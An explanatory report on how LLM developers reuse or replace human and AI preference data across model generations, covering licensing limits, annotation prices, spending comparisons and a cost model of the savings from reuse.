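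Thomson's developers used the response that won most often as the preferred one. They normally used the runner-up as the rejected response, but if the model in training ranked third or lower, they used its response instead to keep the data closer to on-policy. Pan and colleagues found that adding a model's own rejected responses helped little when the preferred responses were poor. Thomson's developers avoided that problem by replacing the preferred responses too.

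Preferred Networks, a Japanese company, combined old and new preference pairs for PLaMo-100B in 2024. It used a public preference dataset, pairs made from the best and worst of eight responses by the model, and pairs with an existing example answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

Some of PLaMo's prompts came from a public collection of Arena conversations. After training, Preferred Networks found that the collection contained eight English prompts from MT-Bench, a test it was using to evaluate the model. Reusing public prompts can therefore inflate a model's test results, even if every response is new.

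NVIDIA handled its fine-tuning data for 3.5 Super, which consists of examples to imitate rather than preference pairs, in a similar way. It kept the reasoning problems it had used for Ultra but had a newer model, Kimi K3, write new solutions to the mathematics and science problems. It also replaced responses in its chat data with ones from more recent models. NVIDIA evidently expected the problems to stay useful longer than the answers.

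### DeepSeek and the developers of closed models

DeepSeek carried over a judge from one model to the next. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the company used V3 to judge open-ended answers during V3's own training. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, V3 picked the better response in 87.0% of cases, and in 89.6% when its choice was decided by a majority of six votes.

DeepSeek used V3 to label 66,000 pairs of responses for R1, its later reasoning model. V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order to reduce any preference for the first or second position. DeepSeek then trained a reward model on these labels, using the same architecture as R1. The reward model would therefore have learned V3's biases along with its sound judgements.

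*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also mentions "a similar distribution of preference pairs and training prompts" to V3's. DeepSeek may have trained the reward model on V3's pairs or on new ones about similar subjects.

Outsiders know even less about the leading closed models. In 2024, *HelpSteer2* named GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the models that had benefited from preference data, and noted that developers had disclosed little about the data behind most such models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. Without this information, outsiders can't tell how much of the data came from earlier models.

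Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, directly or through vendors. So the companies were buying new human judgements, but they may have been adding them to old ones, as Anthropic did for the models it described in 2022. Anthropic's practice could have changed since then.

Lambert also notes that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with all its human preference data and an account of how the data was collected. He considers the HelpSteer datasets the largest recent releases of human preferences used for particular models. Most reuse that outsiders can trace therefore involves data that companies chose to publish, and companies may treat their private comparisons differently.

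### Permission to reuse preference data

A developer may have old comparisons that would help a new model but lack permission to use them. Lambert warns that vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data they have bought. Such a clause prevents other developers from getting the data from the buyer, though it need not stop the buyer from training its own next model on it. Contracts also determine whether a vendor can sell the same comparisons to another customer. These contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell how often vendors resell comparisons or how much exclusive rights cost.

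Permission to train on data is separate from permission to publish it. LLM-jp gives each dataset a release level, and one level allows the project to train public models on the data but not to redistribute it. Its agreement for a collection of human-written Japanese instructions and answers explicitly allows it to release models trained on the data, including for commercial use. A developer that expects to reuse comparisons would want its contract to cover later models just as explicitly.

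The terms of use for the models that wrote or judged the responses can add further restrictions. Liu and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict using its services to train competing models without approval. Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 set naming rules for released models trained on Llama's outputs, and extra conditions for developers with very large numbers of users.

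LLM-jp checks how a public dataset was made, as far as public documents allow. It rejects the dataset if its creators used a model with such terms, even if the dataset itself has a permissive licence. This rule is stricter than a simple reading of licences requires, but Liu and colleagues say some terms leave the legal position uncertain. That uncertainty is reason enough for a project to avoid the data if it wants anyone to be able to reuse its models.

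Wang and colleagues say that OpenAI's terms can limit the use of UltraFeedback in some commercial settings because its original labels came from GPT-4. Many of the experiments on reusing preference pairs used UltraFeedback, so a company that wants to apply their findings may have to find different data or at least new labels. HH-RLHF, Open Assistant and the HelpSteer datasets have licences that permit commercial use, which helps explain why developers return to them.

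Developers have found several ways around these restrictions. For the HelpSteer3 prompts taken from ChatGPT conversations, NVIDIA kept the users' messages but had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier replies. It also signed a contract with Mistral that let it publish responses from two Mistral models under a permissive licence. Preferred Networks used only the prompts from the Arena collection, because the licence allowed commercial use of the prompts but not the models' responses.

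LLM-jp solved a similar problem in its pre-training data by replacing the judge model. An existing dataset of educational web pages relied on a Llama model's ratings of 450,000 documents. LLM-jp had Qwen3-32B rate the same documents with the same instructions and trained a new classifier on the ratings. It then ran the classifier on 24.5 billion documents, which took about a day and a half on 128 processors. A developer could relabel old preference pairs in the same way, but the labels would reflect the new judge's preferences, and the developer would still have to remove any restricted responses.

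A developer reusing its own model's responses and its own annotators' labels should face the fewest restrictions, provided that its vendor contract allows the reuse. If a competitor's model labeled the responses instead, the competitor's terms may restrict use of the labels, even though the developer's own model wrote the responses.

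## What new preference data costs compared with reuse

Annotation vendors keep their prices in private contracts, so most of the public figures come from a former customer, Lambert, who bought preference data while working at Hugging Face, before he joined the Allen Institute for AI. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate, but he has first-hand knowledge only of small contracts and has to guess what the largest developers pay.

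### Prices and contract sizes

Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, delivered over six weeks. Buyers discard more of the early batches than the later ones, so they get less usable data than that sum suggests. If each comparison costs $10, the contract buys 50,000 comparisons, but if a third are unusable, the buyer is left with about 33,000 at $15 each. Vendors often discount the first batches to win repeat business, which offsets some of the loss. Lambert also thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that never contribute to a final model.

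*Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of Lambert's textbook, puts the price of a single human comparison at $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A label from a language model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. *The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post in favour of AI feedback, uses a much lower human price of $0.30 to $0.67 per pair, taken from a 2024 paper. This figure is unlikely to be a deliberate understatement, because a low human price weakens the case for AI feedback. But it leaves out project management, quality control and the annotation platform, which buyers also pay for.

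Prices vary so widely because annotators are paid for their time. Lambert explained in *RLHF 201*, a January 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, that the cost rises roughly in line with the minutes each task takes, so every extra question on the form adds to it. At an illustrative $40 an hour, a five-minute comparison costs about $3.30 in wages. A specialist on $100 an hour who takes an hour to check a proof costs 30 times as much.

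In the same interview, Lambert estimated that Meta spent $6 million to $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. He had earlier suggested $20 million to $30 million, but had applied the price of a whole conversation to each of Meta's data points. Meta counted every turn as a separate comparison, so its roughly 1.5 million data points might have come from only 400,000 conversations. The lower estimate works out at $15 to $20 per conversation or $4 to $5 per comparison, so anyone using a quoted price needs to know which unit it covers.

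In Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training* (2024), Lambert guesses from the Llama 2 figures and rumours that preference data for Llama 3.1 cost $10 million to $20 million or more. Smaller developers cannot afford this. The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training* describes human preference data as too expensive even for the Allen Institute, which a billionaire's estate backs. The institute used GPT-4o to judge the responses for Tülu 3, at about 4 cents a prompt. At $1 to $10 per prompt, human judgements would have cost between $271,000 and $2.7 million.

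### Spending on human data and on compute

Estimates of how much developers spend on human data relative to compute differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, added up the 2024 revenue of large labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. The total was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

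They counted only each model's final training run, which makes data look relatively expensive. Lambert objected to such figures in the Latent Space interview because a developer does tens or hundreds of runs for every one it reports. The vendors' revenue also comes from more than these six models, and from much more than preference pairs.

Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 per example. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in compute and used around 140,000 training examples. If experts had labelled them all at $100 each, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. But MiniMax did not report paying anything close to that, and examples for training a reasoning model usually have answers that a program can check.

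Figures for 2026 support the opposite conclusion. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year. About 91% of it, or $560 million, came from developers of foundation models. Anthropic, one of those customers, spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mercor's sales to all foundation-model developers equalled about 6% of that amount. Mercor is only one vendor, though, and Anthropic's bill presumably includes running its models for customers.

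OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast of $500 million a year for training data of all kinds, an amount OpenAI expected to fall. The two forecasts may not cover the same year, but if they do, spending on data is less than 2% of spending on training. Human data is evidently a large expense, though small compared with the leading developers' other spending.

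### A model of the saving from reuse

Suppose each new model needs preference data worth as much to it as *n* fresh pairs, at a price of *c* per pair. A developer plans *K* models in succession. Old pairs keep a share *r* of their value, the retention rate, each time one model replaces another. The developer can buy a complete new set for every model, or keep the old pairs and buy only enough new ones to make up the loss:

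$$\text{Buying afresh} = Knc \qquad\qquad \text{Topping up} = nc\,\big[1 + (K-1)(1-r)\big]$$

The first model needs all *n* pairs either way. For the second, the old set is worth *rn* fresh pairs, so the developer buys (1 − *r*)*n* more. The combined set is then worth *n* fresh pairs to the second model, so the developer again buys (1 − *r*)*n* for the third. The table gives the results for five models that each need 100,000 pairs at $10 each.

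| Retention rate | New pairs for each later model | Total cost, five models | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (buying afresh) | 100,000 | $5.0 million | none |
| 0.1 | 90,000 | $4.6 million | $0.4 million |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | $3.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | $1.4 million | $3.6 million |

These retention rates are illustrative. The experiments on training with other models' pairs did not measure *r* for human comparisons passed from one generation to the next. The rates calculated from their results, between 0.2 and 2.3, are for AI-labelled pairs.

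When the Latent Space hosts asked Lambert how fast preference data loses value, he replied that the first batch is not much use by the time the fifth arrives, but added, "We don't really know". He guessed that 20% to 40% of Meta's Llama data would be useful to other people. He was allowing for poor-quality data as well as age, so this is not an estimate of *r*. If *r* were in that range, topping up would cost between $3.4 million and $4.2 million.

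Losing the first batch may not cost much, because early batches tend to be small. Meta's first weekly batch for Llama 2 contained 5,561 comparisons and its fourteenth contained 249,356, as Meta took on more annotators and they became faster. At $5 each, the first batch cost about $28,000. The first seven batches together supplied only a fifth of the comparisons.

How much the saving matters also depends on the developer's budget. OpenAI's planned training budget for 2026 is about $3.7 million an hour, so $2 million spread over five models would hardly influence its decision. A developer whose whole data budget is one $500,000 contract might be unable to get any human comparisons for a second model without the saving.

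### When old pairs cannot replace new ones

At a retention rate of 0.5, the formula counts two old pairs as one new pair, however many old pairs the developer already has. But some old pairs can't replace new ones in any quantity. In the Euro 2024 example, when each answer has its own parameter, adding more comparisons between the two wrong answers would never teach the successor to prefer the short correct answer to the long one.

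A simple correction is to require that at least a share *f* of each model's data be new:

$$\text{New pairs for each later model} = n\,\max(1-r,\; f)$$

If half the data has to be new, five models cost $3.0 million instead of $1.4 million, even when *r* is 0.9. If a quarter is enough, they cost $2.0 million. Both shares have worked in experiments. Li and Khashabi mixed old and new responses equally. In a simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the best fixed-size mixture was one quarter new by the fourth round. Neither team looked for the smallest share that would work, and neither used new human labels.

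The retention rate *r* also depends on how the developer uses the pairs. Meta trained Llama 3's reward models on all its comparisons but used only recent batches for DPO, which is consistent with *r* being higher for reward modeling than for DPO. The rate can even be negative. At Amazon, plain DPO on corrections of older systems' Hindi translations made the new system slightly worse, and buying more such corrections would not have helped.

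However, part of the price of a pair may pay for the prompt, which can be reused even if the old comparison is worthless. Meta's annotators for Llama 2, for example, wrote the prompts as well as judging the responses. A developer that keeps the prompts and pays only for new judgements spends less than *c* on each new pair.

### Preparation and delay

Old pairs also need work before a new model can use them. Someone has to find the labelling instructions, remove outdated facts, check the licences and test whether the data still helps. If this costs *q* for each later model, reuse saves money only when

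$$rnc > q$$

If 100,000 preference pairs cost $10 each, reusing them saves at most $500,000 per model at a retention rate of 0.5 and $100,000 at 0.1. Relabelling the whole set with an AI judge would cost only about $1,000, and buying 400 new human comparisons to test an old reward model would cost $4,000. Engineers are more expensive. If one costs an employer $25,000 a month, four months of preparation cancels the $100,000 saving.

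Delay mostly affects teams that buy new data. Besides the six weeks of delivery, Lambert reports that buyers have to book work in high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Vendors plan their workforce weeks or months in advance, so buyers can't simply postpone the work if a later checkpoint would be a better source of responses. A team whose training is going badly may have to keep paying for comparisons of responses from a model it no longer trusts. New data can therefore be partly out of date when it arrives, especially if the team has not prepared a training pipeline for it.

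Old pairs are available on the first day, so a team can test its pipeline on them while it waits for new ones. Topping up still requires a contract, and a smaller order may wait longer because vendors prioritize large budgets and influential customers. At a retention rate of 0.9, each top-up in the example is worth only $100,000. The early weeks of calibration could use up much of that, so the developer might do better to skip a generation and place one larger order later.

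### Near-ties and the rising price of a useful label

Meta's experience with Llama 2 suggests that the cost of a fresh pair changes between generations, although the model holds it constant. Annotators marked how much better the preferred response was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/ unsure". Over the 14 batches, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of clear preferences fell. Meta attributed the change to improvements in its models, which meant that annotators more often had to choose between two good responses.

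Near-ties are harder to learn from. Meta's final reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of near-ties, not far above chance.

Suppose that 80% of annotators would choose the better response in a clear case and 55% in a near-tie. In the clear case, it takes about 7 judgements to put the majority two standard errors above an even split, which costs $70 at $10 each. In the near-tie, it takes about 400, which costs $4,000. Training combines evidence from many pairs, so a developer doesn't need to settle each one this way, but a single label on a near-tie still provides very little evidence.

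Later comparisons also took more reading. The average response grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last, and the average example, including the earlier conversation, from 547 to 1,008. Annotators paid by the hour would have cost more per comparison even if the choices had stayed as clear.

If the price of a useful new pair rises by half with each generation, buying new pairs for all five models costs $13.2 million, compared with $5 million at a constant price. Topping up at a retention rate of 0.5 costs $7.1 million, so the saving triples even though the old pairs are no more useful. But the model improvements that raise the price also make old mistakes less relevant. If they lower the retention rate to 0.1, topping up costs $12.0 million and most of the saving disappears.

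A developer can avoid some near-ties by choosing what annotators see. Meta used two variants of its model, varied the sampling temperature, and asked annotators to write harder prompts as the model improved. Some near-ties are a sign that the model no longer needs comparisons on that kind of request, so the cheapest option is to stop buying those comparisons.

### Whether AI feedback makes the question unimportant

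AI feedback on 100,000 pairs costs $1,000 at one cent a label, so a complete new set for each of the five models costs $5,000 in total. Reuse at a retention rate of 0.5 would save $2,000 of that, but checking an old reward model on 400 human comparisons would cost $4,000, so there is little financial reason to keep labels this cheap.

When responses are long, the computing can cost more than the labels. Suppose each response is 10,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $10 to generate. Two new responses to each of 100,000 prompts then cost $20,000, or 20 times as much as the labels. The judge also has to read them, which costs another 4 cents a pair at $2 per million tokens. *The Economics of Alignment* estimates that AI feedback is only 11 times cheaper than human feedback, partly because it counts the computing for the whole training process and partly because it assumes a low price for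 human feedback. Even so, many teams can afford a complete refresh with AI feedback but could never buy the same number of human comparisons.

People usually reply that the leading developers still pay for human preferences and guard them closely. Lambert writes that academic studies find AI preferences about as good as human ones, while the industry often regards human data as a "substantial moat", an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. In 2024 he observed that NVIDIA had replaced much of the human data for Nemotron 340B with synthetic data, and that few people considered the result as strong as Llama 3.1, though the two models also differed in many other ways. Mercor's revenue shows that developers still want human expertise, but it doesn't show how much of that money is spent on comparing responses.

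Secrecy is also weak evidence that the data is good. A company may keep data secret because it was expensive or because it would reveal what the company is trying to build. Lambert says nobody has studied whether human data gives developers finer control over a product or a model's personality. He advises beginners to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human feedback later.

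A better reason to keep buying human judgements is to check the model used as a judge. In the Latent Space interview, Lambert put the agreement rate of human preference labels at 60% to 70% and GPT-4's at about 80%. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate, and developers can find its biases only by comparing its choices with people's.

Measuring how often the judge agrees with people requires far fewer human comparisons than labelling the training data. About 400 in each of a dozen subject areas would be enough. Lambert describes another approach, which sends the most difficult pairs to people and the rest to a model. The table compares the costs for 100,000 training pairs per model, with human labels at $10 each and AI labels at one cent each. The last column shows the cost of reusing human comparisons at a retention rate of 0.5 and buying all AI labels again.

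| Source of labels | Cost per model | Five models, all new | Five models, reusing human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label everything | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| People label the hardest 10% | $100,900 | $504,500 | $304,500 |
| AI labels everything, 5,000 human comparisons as a check | $51,000 | $255,000 | $155,000 |
| AI labels everything, no check | $1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

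In the third row, human judgements make up under 5% of the comparisons but 98% of the cost. The hardest 10% of pairs would probably cost more than $10 each, because they take the longest to judge. AI feedback therefore reduces the amount of money at stake by a factor of about 20, but the developer must still decide whether to reuse or replace a smaller set of more valuable human labels.

The number of human comparisons a developer needs depends on the task. Lambert thinks that unless the task involves a lot of private information, most teams don't have to train their own judge, because the leading models have already been trained extensively for judging. A company with its own style guide, such as Amazon in translation, has preferences that a general-purpose judge may not have learned. The company would need human examples to teach the judge as well as to test it.

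Old comparisons are better for training a judge than for testing it. Reward models at Anthropic and Meta were less accurate on newer responses than on older ones, so a developer that tested its judge only on an older model's responses could overestimate how well it would label a newer model's. In the third row of the table, buying all 5,000 test comparisons again for each later model costs $100,000 more over the five models than if reuse supplied half their value. That is a small price for finding out whether the other 100,000 labels can be trusted.
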